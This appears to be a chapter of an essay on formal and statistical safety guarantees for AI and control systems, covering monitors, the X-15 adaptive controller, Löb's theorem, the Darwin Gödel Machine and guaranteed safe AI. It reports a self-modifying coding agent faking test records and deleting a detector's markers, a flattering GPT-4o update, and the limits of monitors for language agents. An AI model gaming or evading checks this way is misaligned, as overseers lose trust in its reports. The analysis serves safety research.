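Rule lists by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, passed on 91 per cent of new maps with random obstacles and 89 per cent of new maps with regular layouts. Many of these maps were larger than any the model had seen while writing the rules. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning passed on 77 and 60 per cent respectively, and lists by two other language models passed on 68 to 94 per cent. Every list passed in a simulation of a Mars rover, but none passed in long games of Pac-Man. For at least one of the two game lengths, the requirement was only slightly easier than the best result any controller could achieve.

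The figure of about 90 per cent measures how often the system could work, not how safe it was. When verification fails, the robot stays where it is, so a poor language model would cause more delays without making the robot more dangerous. In trial runs on grids, stored lists were enough for about 85 to 95 per cent of maps. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while producing a new one took 808 seconds. A robot may be able to wait that long outside a building, but not once it is moving through it.

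Verification also guarantees less here than it does for the tank, because a rule list could pass and still let the robot hit the obstacle up to 30 per cent of the time on the way to each goal. The guarantee assumes the model of the map is exact, including the probability of slipping and the obstacle's route. Arya and colleagues also wrote the vocabulary for the rules by hand, including the term for a move that risks a slip into the obstacle's path, so people had already identified the main danger. The researchers acknowledge these assumptions and note that their results may not carry over to other systems.

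### When there is nothing safe to do

Postponing the run works because a robot that has not started can wait, and the tank's heater can always be turned off safely. Many systems have no such safe option. Suppose the liquid would spoil below 89 °C and still must not exceed 90 °C. The disturbance can lower or raise the temperature by 1 °C, so the same command can give results 2 °C apart. No heater power is certain to keep the liquid within this 1 °C range, so no monitor can guarantee it. The engineers would have to insulate the tank or accept a probability of failure.

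An action that is safe at one moment can be dangerous at another. If an AI agent is moving a company's records to a new database, a monitor can safely stop the agent before it starts. Stopping it after it has deleted the old records but before it has finished copying the new ones could be the worst option.

### Late and false measurements

The tank's monitor depends on accurate, current sensor readings. If the sensor drifts and shows 87 °C when the liquid is at 90 °C, the monitor allows a power of 0.7, and the liquid can reach 92.5 °C. If readings arrive one step late, a reading of 85.5 °C may describe liquid that has since warmed to 90 °C. The monitor would then allow full power, and the liquid could reach 94 °C.

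Engineers can allow for a known delay by adding the largest rise possible during that delay to the reading, and can protect against a faulty sensor by installing several. They must also make sure that the monitor runs on time. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a Simplex system is safe only if its switching rule and fallback run correctly in every control cycle. A crash of the underlying operating system can therefore remove the protection. Sha adds that faults in the unproved component must not be able to corrupt the switching rule or the fallback.

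Safety is harder to guarantee with cameras than with thermometers. A thermometer's error may have a known limit, but a vision system can miss a pedestrian completely, and then even a perfect rule for avoiding pedestrians cannot work. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that such components report how uncertain they are and output "unknown" in conditions they can't handle. A monitor can then slow the car down. This helps when the component reports high uncertainty, but not when it gives a wrong output and reports low uncertainty.

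### Harms that no simple rule can recognise

A monitor needs a rule that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. Engineers can write some useful rules for a language agent, an AI system that carries out open-ended tasks by writing text and using software. For example, they can restrict the agent to certain files, require a person's approval for payments above 100 dollars, and let it email only people in an address book.

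No such rule can determine whether an email is misleading. "The repair will take two days" may be honest on Monday and a lie on Tuesday, depending on facts about the repair that are not in the text. A harmful sentence can therefore look exactly like a harmless one, whereas sorting was easy to monitor because errors are visible in the list itself.

Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. An agent may have permission to read confidential files and to send emails, but not to email the contents of those files. A monitor could block all emails after the agent opens a confidential file, but that would also stop a lot of legitimate work. Such a rule also covers only a combination that somebody has thought of, and an agent with hundreds of possible actions has more combinations than anyone can list.

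Developers can use a second language model to judge each action. It can recognise many harms that a fixed rule would miss, but it is also a learned component, so developers have to test it to gain confidence in it. It may also fail in the same cases as the first model, just as separately written programs often fail on the same inputs.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that large AI models in vehicles, drones and robots should interpret scenes and suggest plans, but not control the machine directly. They would put a Simplex layer with a verified fallback between the learned controller and the physical world. This is practical for a drone because rules about distance and speed cover most of the ways it can hurt someone. An agent that gives advice or negotiates by email does harm through what people believe after reading its messages, and nobody has a formula for those beliefs like the one for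 the tank's temperature.

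## Keeping a guarantee when the system changes itself

The tank's monitor still works after every nightly update because its proof does not depend on the controller. When nobody can write such a monitor, the guarantee must cover the part that changes, so any change could invalidate it. How hard it is to keep the guarantee depends on whether the system adjusts a few settings, relearns its behaviour from new data or rewrites its own program.

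### The X-15's adaptive controller

In the 1950s, engineers were already building aircraft that adjusted their own settings. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that could fly at six times the speed of sound and climb above 100 km. At that height there is so little air that moving the tail has almost no effect, while lower down a small movement turns the aircraft sharply. A controller with fixed settings therefore suits only part of the flight.

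One of the three X-15s therefore had a controller that adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly it moved the tail in response to an error in the aircraft's rotation. Too low a gain lets errors persist, and too high a gain makes the aircraft overcorrect and start to oscillate. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised the gain until it detected slight oscillations, and lowered it if they grew. Its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics. Engineers once replaced part of the tail with a distorted part from another aircraft, and the handling did not change.

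The method assumed that the controller could detect the oscillations caused by an excessive gain. But the machinery that moved the tail had a maximum speed, and a large command could push it to that limit. The resulting slow, strong signal hid the faster oscillations, so the controller raised the gain when it should have lowered it. The tail then swung back and forth as fast as it could. Because the same surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a large demand for one could leave no control over the other. NASA reports two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll for this reason.

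The same problem occurred on the aircraft's last flight, on 15 November 1967. The pilot, Michael Adams, entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound and recovered, but the controller went into a sustained oscillation and could not steady the aircraft. It broke apart, and Adams was killed. The controller was only one of the causes. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) also describes electrical and instrument failures and flaws in the cockpit's design, which affected the pilot's decisions.

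### What a stability proof assumes

The X-15's controller had no proof of stability, because most of the mathematics for such proofs came later. A simple example shows how they work. Let e be the error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. Without a controller the error grows at a rate a, which nobody knows, and the controller counteracts it with gain k:

de/dt = a·e − k·e

The controller raises the gain for as long as there is an error:

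dk/dt = e²

To prove that this is stable, define a quantity V that measures how far the system is from where it should be:

V = e² + (k − a − 1)²

V changes at the rate 2e²(a − k) + 2e²(k − a − 1), which simplifies to −2e². V therefore never increases, so the error and the gain stay bounded, and the error approaches zero. The proof works for any constant a, and the controller doesn't need its value.

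The equations also assume that the tail can deliver a correction of any size, an assumption that a real flight can break. Suppose the tail can correct at most 10 units per second, and a is 2. Once the error exceeds 5, it would grow by more than 10 units per second without correction, so no gain can bring it back.

The equations also leave out disturbances. In steady turbulence the error never disappears, so the gain keeps rising. Because a real aircraft responds with a slight delay, a high enough gain causes oscillations. In the early 1980s Charles Rohrs and colleagues at MIT showed that several adaptive controllers with published stability proofs could become unstable because of small disturbances and fast motions that the proofs left out. Later designs stop adjusting the gain when the error is small, or keep it within fixed limits.

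In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky designed a modern controller for the X-15 with a stability proof that accounts for the tail's limits. They simulated the 1967 flight, representing the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one tail surface. The simulated aircraft was lost under the original controller but completed the flight under the new one. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with today's controllers.

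The simulation does not establish that the new controller would have prevented the crash. The controller's proof assumes a loss of control effectiveness and a known limit on the tail's movement, and the simulation tested it on those same problems. Dydek and colleagues also used a simple control program in place of the pilot, and they could not reproduce every event of the flight, including the recovery from the spin. If misleading instruments contributed to Adams's decisions, a stability proof for the controller would not have fixed that problem.

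### Testing each update

No short equation describes a component that relearns its behaviour, because each update can change millions of numbers. Developers usually test each new version and install it only if it passes. Even a good test sometimes accepts a bad version, and these errors accumulate over many updates.

Suppose the chance of accepting each bad candidate is 5 per cent. If 100 bad candidates come up for testing and the results are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is

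1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 per cent.

With ten bad candidates it is still about 40 per cent.

One solution is to fix the total risk in advance and divide it among the updates. For example, the test for update k could have an error probability of 0.05/(k(k + 1)), which equals 0.05/k − 0.05/(k + 1). When these terms are added, everything cancels except the first and last parts, so the total after n updates is 0.05 − 0.05/(n + 1). This stays below 5 per cent however many updates there are. The test results do not have to be independent, because the chance of at least one error is never greater than the sum of the separate chances.

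The price is longer testing. The 3/n rule allowed a 5 per cent error for a single system. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for update k takes about

1,000 × ln(k(k + 1)/0.05)

tests without a failure. That is about 3,700 for the first update and 12,200 for the hundredth. The number rises slowly, but the tank's operators can fit only 500 test runs into a night. The first update would take them over a week and the first hundred more than five years, so they would have to update the controller less often or accept a higher failure rate.

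The calculation also requires fresh test cases for each update, because developers who keep reusing the same cases tend to select versions that happen to do well on them.

Testers can also undermine a test by checking the results after every run and stopping as soon as the candidate passes. Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, simulated 1,000 candidates that succeeded 89.9 per cent of the time, just short of the required 90 per cent. A standard test repeated after each result accepted 190 of them. A test that divided its permitted error among all these checks accepted none, but the median number of results needed to approve candidates that succeeded 98 per cent of the time rose from 54 to 240. A version that also allowed for results that influence one another needed 1,461.

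None of this helps if the tests measure the wrong property. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The update had done well in the usual tests and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had noticed that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured flattery.

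### Approving changes in advance

American law already has a procedure for medical devices that change after approval. The Food and Drug Administration normally has to review any significant change to a device, which is impractical for software that its makers retrain regularly. In December 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

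In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks makers of devices that use AI to describe the planned changes, provide a protocol for carrying them out and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, including the results it must achieve. For example, a plan for software that looks for strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, as long as every version detects at least 95 per cent of the strokes in a set of test scans. Using the same software to look for tumours would be outside the plan and need a new application.

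A fixed standard like this is safer than comparing each version only with the previous one. If each version were allowed to be up to one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could lower the detection rate by ten points.

The plan extends the approval from one version to every version the procedure can produce. It involves no mathematical proof, so it depends on the quality of the tests and on the company following its protocol. It works only for changes the company can describe in advance, which excludes a system that can rewrite its program in unforeseen ways.

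### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a system that can rewrite any part of its own program, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. It begins with a program for its ordinary task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own initial code, what is known about its surroundings, and a utility function, which is a formula for how good an outcome is. It then works as follows:

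1. Run the ordinary program and the proof search side by side.
2. Look for a new piece of code and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher expected utility than continuing as before.
3. If the search finds both, make the switch.

"Continuing as before" includes continuing to search for better changes, so a proof that switching is better also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a later improvement. The machine can also replace the proof search itself, since it is part of the program. For example, a tank controller of this kind might find a faster way to calculate the same heater commands, prove that the two methods always agree, and adopt the faster one.

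Every change is an improvement if the axioms are true, which is a large assumption. An axiom that limits the tank's disturbance to 1 °C is no more reliable here than in any other proof. If the utility function rewards the wrong outcome, the machine will make provable improvements towards that outcome. As Schmidhuber acknowledges, the machine must also ignore improvements that it cannot prove. For most useful changes to a complicated program, such as a new way of planning or a different set of learned numbers, nobody knows how to prove that the results will be better. No one has built a Gödel machine that does useful work on this scale.

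### Löb's theorem

A more fundamental problem arises when a machine considers a successor that will also act only on proofs. The machine can't foresee everything its successor will do, so it needs a general reason to approve it. The obvious reason is that the successor will take only actions it has proved safe, and whatever it proves is true. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, 2013) explains why a machine can't use this reasoning if its successor uses the same logic.

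The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any logic that includes basic arithmetic. If such a logic can prove "if P is provable in this logic, then P is true" for some statement P, then it can also prove P.

1. Construct a statement L that is equivalent to "if Prov(L), then P". A standard technique makes it possible for a statement to refer to itself in this way.
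2. Assume Prov(L). The logic then also proves the equivalent statement, "if Prov(L), then P".
3. Whenever the logic proves something, it can prove that it has done so, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. It therefore proves Prov(L) as well, and combining this with step 2 gives a proof of P. So Prov(P) holds.
4. By the original supposition, P follows from Prov(P).
5. Steps 2 to 4 show that if Prov(L), then P. The logic can carry out this whole argument itself, and its conclusion is L, so it has proved L.
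6. The logic can now prove Prov(L) too. Together with L, this gives P.

Let P be the false statement "full power is always safe for the tank". If the machine's logic could prove that P is true if P is provable in that logic, it could also prove P. A logic that proves only true statements therefore can't prove this about P, so the machine can't approve a successor on the ground that whatever the successor proves is true.

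The theorem does not show that the successor is unsafe, and the machine can still approve the successor for other reasons. For example, the machine can read the successor's code and see that every command passes through the tank's monitor. It can then prove that the liquid will stay at or below 90 °C without relying on anything the successor might prove.

### Ways round the theorem

A machine can approve a successor that uses a weaker logic. Suppose each logic in a numbered sequence can prove that everything the logic below it proves is true. A machine with logic 10 can then approve a successor with logic 9, which can approve one with logic 8. But each generation can prove less than the one before, and a simple sequence like this eventually ends.

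Another option is to keep the original proof checker permanently. Each new version can find proofs by any method, but it can act on them only after the original checker has accepted them. The original machine never has to assume that future proofs will be valid, because the checker examines each one when it arrives. However, the system can never replace its checker or adopt a logic whose proofs the checker cannot check.

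Probabilities may also help. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it calculates. It learns to treat its own future probabilities as approximately reliable, which Löb's theorem does not rule out. However, the result holds in the long run, so it does not guarantee that a given change is safe, and the algorithm is far too slow to use.

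In *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014), Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares describe a different problem, which arises when a machine trusts its successors too readily. Suppose a machine must press a button but can do so at any time. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button is pressed, so it need not press it now. Its successor and every later one reason the same way. Each machine believes it has a proof that the goal will be achieved, but none ever presses the button.

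These difficulties concern what a machine can justify to itself. People can't prove that their own reasoning is free of contradictions either, yet they have good grounds for trusting arithmetic. The designers of a self-rewriting system can accept its logic on such grounds and let it make any change it can justify without the step that Löb's theorem rules out. But they can't leave the question of whether to trust that logic entirely to the system and expect each version to give the next one unlimited approval.

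### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues published in 2025, replaces proof with testing. It is a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and repair software, including its own code. The researchers kept the language model unchanged, so the system could rewrite only the code around it, such as its tools for editing files and its method of working through a task.

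The system keeps an archive of earlier versions. In each round it selects a version, usually one with a high score or few descendants, and has that version study its failures and modify its own code. The new version then attempts benchmark tasks. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's, because a low-scoring version sometimes leads to a good one later.

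Over 80 rounds, the success rate of the best version rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, which consists of real software faults, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench gain is too large to be chance, since a score near 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. But many individual steps were small enough to be chance, and picking the highest of dozens of scores makes the best version look slightly better than it is.

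The system also learned to satisfy checks without doing what they were meant to measure. Some versions produced false records of tests they had never run. When the researchers asked the system to reduce these fabrications, one version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. The researchers noticed because they had kept a full history of the changes and ran everything in a sandbox. A Gödel machine with the same scoring rule would have had the same incentive, and its proof of improvement would only have confirmed that removing the markers raised the score.

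Statistical testing is a middle course between proof and simple benchmark scores. Lanotte describes the Statistical Gödel Machine (2025), which accepts a change only if it passes a statistical test, and keeps the total risk of error over all changes within a fixed limit. This addresses the risk that changes which passed by luck will accumulate, but it doesn't protect against a change that corrupts the score itself. To prevent that, the scoring program has to be out of the system's reach, as the tank's monitor is.

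### Does the system have to stop changing?

Gumbau Mezquita argues that a lasting safety certificate is possible only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. He considers an update rule that turns any program into a new version and makes at least one safe program unsafe. He proves that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. The result follows from Rice's theorem and is correct under his conditions.

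The mistake is in what he concludes from it. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but he infers that nobody can certify any program that keeps changing. A small example shows that this is false. Take programs that receive a whole number and may answer with another, and call a program safe if its answer to 0 is 0. Let each update do the following:

- Add 1 to the answers to 2, 3, 4 and all higher numbers.
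- Leave the answer to 1 as it is.
- Keep the answer to 0, unless the answer to 1 is 5. In that case, change the answer to 0 to 1.

This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, as the theorem requires. The theorem also requires that a program that never answers anything is unsafe and stays unsafe, which is true here if the update works out the answer to 1 first. Suppose the initial program answers 0 to everything. Its answer to 1 is 0 and no update changes that, so no update changes its answer to 0 either. This short argument proves that the program will always be safe, even though the updates go on for ever and each one changes its behaviour.

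The proof uses the invariant that the answers to 0 and 1 are both 0. A designer can look for a similar invariant in a real system, and choose the update rule so that one exists. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply if a designer restricts the changes a system can make, but he treats this as giving up generality. How much generality a system loses depends on the restriction. The tank's controller, for example, can adopt any program as long as the monitor stays in place.

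He also argues that AI supervisors cannot solve the problem, because a supervisor weaker than the system observes only part of its behaviour, and an equally powerful one needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. The claim about weaker supervisors assumes that they can only sample behaviour. A proof checker is much weaker than the AI model that writes the proofs, but the proofs it checks can cover every case. The argument is stronger against supervisors that do work by sampling, as most current tests of AI systems do.

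His point about timing is more useful in practice. If a new version starts work before it has been fully checked, it operates without a certificate. He suggests that the system could halt until the result arrives. Often the previous version can keep running in the meantime, provided its own certificate still applies.

### Letting AI revise the safety rules

Sometimes the rule itself needs to change. Lanotte gives the example of a hospital monitor with the rule that staff must respond to a patient's oxygen alarm within a certain time in at least 90 per cent of cases. If the ward's staffing or equipment changes, the rule may no longer be suitable. An AI system could propose a better one, but it could also remove violations by weakening the rule.

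In his design, an untrusted AI system proposes revisions, and a separate, simple program accepts or rejects them. The designers specify a protected core that no revision may change. In the hospital, this core would include the critical alarms and the requirement that somebody respond to them. The designers also limit how far the times and percentages may change. The simple program rejects any proposal that breaks these restrictions and tests the others on alarms that occur after the proposal, so the AI system can't tailor its proposal to the test data.

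Lanotte proves that the restrictions hold after any number of revisions, but also shows that they are not enough. If 1 per cent of alarms are critical and staff miss all of them but respond to every other alarm, the overall success rate is still 99 per cent. The rule passes easily, and its text still contains the protected core, even though that core no longer protects anyone.

The solution is to approve a change only if responses to critical alarms also pass a separate test. In a simulation of 30,000 alarms, the AI system proposed extending the permitted response time from 3 units to 8. Overall, 95.3 per cent of responses met the new limit, but only 60.8 per cent of responses to critical alarms did. A test of the overall rate alone approved the proposal after 3,321 alarms, while the version with the separate test never approved it. The proposal would have weakened the protection unintentionally,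 because the AI system ranked proposals by the overall success rate and never received the figure for critical alarms.

The separate test can be slow when critical cases are rare. Even with no failures, the test requires 928 critical alarms to establish a success rate of 90 per cent at the level of certainty Lanotte chose. If 1 per cent of alarms are critical, the ward would have to wait for about 92,800 alarms. The design also allows only one proposal for each version of the rule, so if that proposal never passes, the rule can't change again.

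It divides the permitted error among revisions, giving each one half as much as the one before. This works well for the handful of revisions in his experiments, but later revisions need many more tests. With a total error of 5 per cent, ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 at the hundredth revision would take about 72,000 tests without a failure, compared with 12,200 under the division described earlier.

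If the system revises a rule while an alarm is still waiting for a response, Lanotte's design always applies the rule that was in force when the alarm went off. Otherwise the system could make a late response count as on time by changing the rule while the patient waited.

The certificate covers only the alarms in the test. Lanotte points out that two wards could produce identical records up to the day the new rule takes effect and behave differently afterwards. Extending the result to future alarms requires assuming that conditions stay the same, which past data cannot prove. If half the night staff leave the following week, the certificate will still be correct about the old alarms, but it will be poor evidence that staff will answer the next one.

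## Guarantees about effects in the outside world

Any guarantee about a system's effects on its surroundings depends on assumptions about how those surroundings behave. The tank's guarantee covers the liquid as well as the heater command only because someone wrote an equation for how the tank responds to heat. That equation is a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to a system's actions. Some researchers want to write world models for roads, laboratories and hospitals, and to let powerful AI systems act only once the effects have been proved acceptable. Others think nobody can model such places well enough for the proof to mean much.

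### A model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the most complete version of the plan. It argues that tests can't support strong guarantees because conditions change. A self-driving car may cover a million miles safely, but that record no longer applies if other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them. The paper compares AI with bridges, where better theory made failures much rarer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade.

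A guaranteed safe AI system, as they define it, comes with three other parts:

- The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and gives the states that could follow, with their probabilities. If nobody knows the right probabilities, it can give a whole set of possible ones.
- The safety specification takes the system's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, together with the world model, and assigns them a number from 0 to 1. This could be the probability that nobody gets hurt.
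- The verifier calculates that number or proves limits on it. The system may run if the result is in a range that people have agreed to accept.

The tank example already has all three parts. Its world model is the equation for the next temperature, which allows any disturbance from −1 to 1 °C without assigning probabilities. The specification gives 1 if the liquid always stays at or below 90 °C and 0 otherwise. The verifier is the person or program that checks the proof of the invariant.

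Nobody needs to understand how the AI system itself works, because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect, as the tank's monitor does. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect that a world model will often be easier to understand than a system that acts well in that world. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, which is far too little space to describe a strong player's skill.

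### Grades of strength

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

| Part | Lowest grade | A middle grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
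| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: handwritten rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every situation |
| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proven limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

They consider only verifiers of grade 8 or above strong enough. A grade 8 verifier can stop after a limited time and report how much it has not yet covered. Grade 9 requires a proven limit on the probability of failure, and includes ordinary formal proofs, where the limit is zero if the world model is right.

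A high grade for one part can't make up for a low grade for another. A grade 1 world model is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, so even a flawless proof about what happens in that simulator may not hold outside it. Designers can, however, use different grades within one system, for example by modeling a car's sensors very accurately and the people crossing the road only roughly.

The specification is difficult for a different reason. It needs formulas for words such as "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues suggest one in which each outcome gets a value between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a default, the value people would normally expect. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome below the default when another action would have led to a better one.

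Suppose the default outcome for a patient on her usual medicine is 0.8. If an AI adviser tells her to stop taking it and she ends up at 0.4, the advice has harmed her. If the adviser fails to mention a new drug that would have brought her to 0.9, she stays at 0.8 and is not harmed. If the default were 0.9, the same omission would count as harmful. The formula therefore makes the disagreement precise but doesn't settle it, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that applying it in a realistic world model would be very hard.

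### From a proof to a bound on harm

A proof about a world model supports a claim about the real world only if someone can estimate how often the model is wrong. Suppose the verifier has proved that the specification holds for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) in each step. Then the specification holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

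If the proof itself allows a probability of failure δ, the total chance of failure is at most δ + nε.

Suppose each of the tank's steps lasts a minute and its equation is wrong in one step in a million, perhaps because of an unusually hot inflow. The guaranteed probability that the liquid stays within its limit is then about 99.86 per cent over a day, which has 1,440 steps, and about 59 per cent over a year. The real figure is probably much higher, since the liquid won't overheat every time the equation is wrong, but the proof doesn't establish this. To guarantee less than a 1 per cent chance of failure per year, the owner would need an equation that is wrong in no more than about one step in 52 million.

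The value of ε has to come from measurements or expert judgement, because no proof can supply it. This value can also depend on the AI system. If a world model wrongly predicts good grip on one kind of wet road, a route planner that looks for the fastest safe route will favour that road. The better a system is at searching for good plans, the more often it will find plans that look good only because of a mistake in the model. An ε measured with a simple controller may therefore be far too low for a capable one.

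Dalrymple and colleagues suggest checking during operation whether the surroundings still match the model, and handing control to a trusted backup if they don't. They would also approve some systems only for a limited period, after which someone must verify them again. This makes n smaller, but the benefit depends on whether someone updates the model at each renewal. If not, 365 one-day guarantees multiply to the same 59 per cent as a single guarantee for the year.

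### Provable safety down to the hardware

A year before they contributed to the 2024 proposal, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a stronger claim in the title of a paper, calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

The design, as Dalrymple and colleagues summarise it, begins with hardware, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the chips. In the Rowhammer attack, for example, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which the program has no permission to change. A proof about the software would not cover this. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want sensors, memory and processors that each come with a proof based on physics, and that are guaranteed to reveal any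 failure or tampering. Engineers would combine these into larger systems, and the proof for each system would build on the proofs for its components.

The design also avoids neural networks where possible. AI tools would either write ordinary programs to do the same job or extract the method a network has learned and turn it into code that people can verify. The world models would be built in layers that ultimately rest on the laws of physics. For example, a model of a fluid would rest on a model of its molecules, which would rest on a model of atoms.

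Some of the products Dalrymple and colleagues have in mind are modest, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place, stop after a certain time or respond to a remote switch. They think such products may be feasible even if the most ambitious parts of the programme are not.

A theorem makes an attack impossible only while its assumptions hold. Proof is attractive against a very capable opponent because intelligence doesn't help anyone do the impossible, but such an opponent would look for a way to break one of the assumptions, as the inventors of Rowhammer did. If every protection without a proof will eventually fail, as "the only path" suggests, then so will every protection whose proof relies on an unproved assumption about the world.

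### Can anyone model the world well enough?

In 2024 Andrew Dickson wrote the most detailed critique of these plans, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that guaranteed safe AI expects strong proofs, which go far beyond the useful estimates that structural engineers make of forces and tolerances in buildings and bridges. This weakens the comparison between AI and bridges. Better theory made bridges much safer, but engineers relied on approximate models and generous safety margins rather than proofs that a bridge would stand.

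Dickson argues that nobody has ever produced such a proof for a system operating in the physical world, and he expects this to continue for two main reasons. First, a prediction needs the exact initial state of the system, which nobody can measure well enough. The problem is worst where small errors grow. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments ten times more accurate extend the forecast by less than a week. Second, no set of rules for biology or human behaviour is complete enough to reason from.

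Omohundro replied that physicists do have a complete set of laws for everything in ordinary experience. The standard model of particle physics and general relativity fail only in extreme places such as black holes. Each branch of engineering has its own models, which experiments and theory connect to those laws. He also pointed out that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones so that a proof is possible.

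The second point is good, and it is the same answer one can give to Rice's theorem. The first doesn't answer the objection, because the laws of physics don't specify initial conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Omohundro, accept this in their paper, noting that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

Their own answer relies on cautious models, which allow for a range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe in all of them. For example, the tank's engineers could assume disturbances of up to 2 °C instead of 1 °C. A guarantee would still be possible, because the liquid would never warm up with the heater off, but the monitor would have to limit power to (89.5 − m)/5 and turn the heater off above a reading of 89.5. The highest reading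 at which the tank can hold a steady temperature without disturbances would fall from 88.5 to 87.5 °C. Losing one degree is reasonable in exchange for a model that is wrong much less often. The engineers couldn't assume much larger disturbances, because at 3 °C no heater setting is safe.

They suggest treating people the same way. A model of a street could allow a pedestrian to move in any direction at any speed up to a sprint, without estimating which is likely. A car that is safe in all these cases is safe whatever the pedestrian is thinking. This works because people can move only so fast. But how someone may react to advice has no similar limit. If the model allows a reader to respond to any sentence in any way, no sentence is provably harmless, and the verifier would have to block them all.

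Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can make complicated plans that work reliably, and that this ability would show that accurate world models are possible. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a system may need to know about only one vulnerability to cause harm, while a guarantee of safety must account for all of them. The system's knowledge may also be spread across billions of learned numbers, in a form that no auditor can read.

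### Moving the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on automatically generated inputs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that he likes formal methods but thinks many papers claim too much for them.

One of his objections is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools. This is a serious problem for proving anything about the model's internal calculations, but not for a verifier that checks only the model's outputs.

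His objection to world models is harder to answer. He says that Dalrymple and colleagues have moved the problem instead of solving it, because they now have to convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen. Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets outsiders challenge them. A list of threats does that too. But with a formal model, a verifier can also find dangerous combinations of events that nobody thought to list, if the model includes each event.

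Hatfield-Dodds's main example is DNA. He says Tegmark and Omohundro propose that machines that make DNA to order should have to prove that each sequence is safe for people. He says such a proof would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and that it would also involve quantum chemistry.

Dalrymple and colleagues summarize the proposal more narrowly, as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, checking for them is an ordinary problem of comparing texts, and a proof is quite realistic. It would offer no protection against a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list. They also describe a more ambitious version, which would reject any sequence that could help to produce something harmful. They specify its world model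 as the relationship between molecular structures and disease, which is the knowledge that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

Their other examples vary just as widely. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, the world model consists of conditions on the program's inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. For a system that diagnoses illnesses, it is a model of the human body, and for one that stabilises the climate, it is a model of the climate under different interventions. Critics and supporters could agree about the program translator and the climate system and still disagree about whether guaranteed safe AI is possible.

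### Perception contracts

Engineers understand how a self-driving car moves, but the car relies on cameras and a neural network to estimate its position, and nobody can list every image that might fool the network. Nautilus' *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes how Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues got around this problem.

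Their idea is to prove that the vehicle is safe as long as the network's error stays within a certain range, which they call a perception contract. Similarly, a driver whose speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping the needle at least 5 below the limit.

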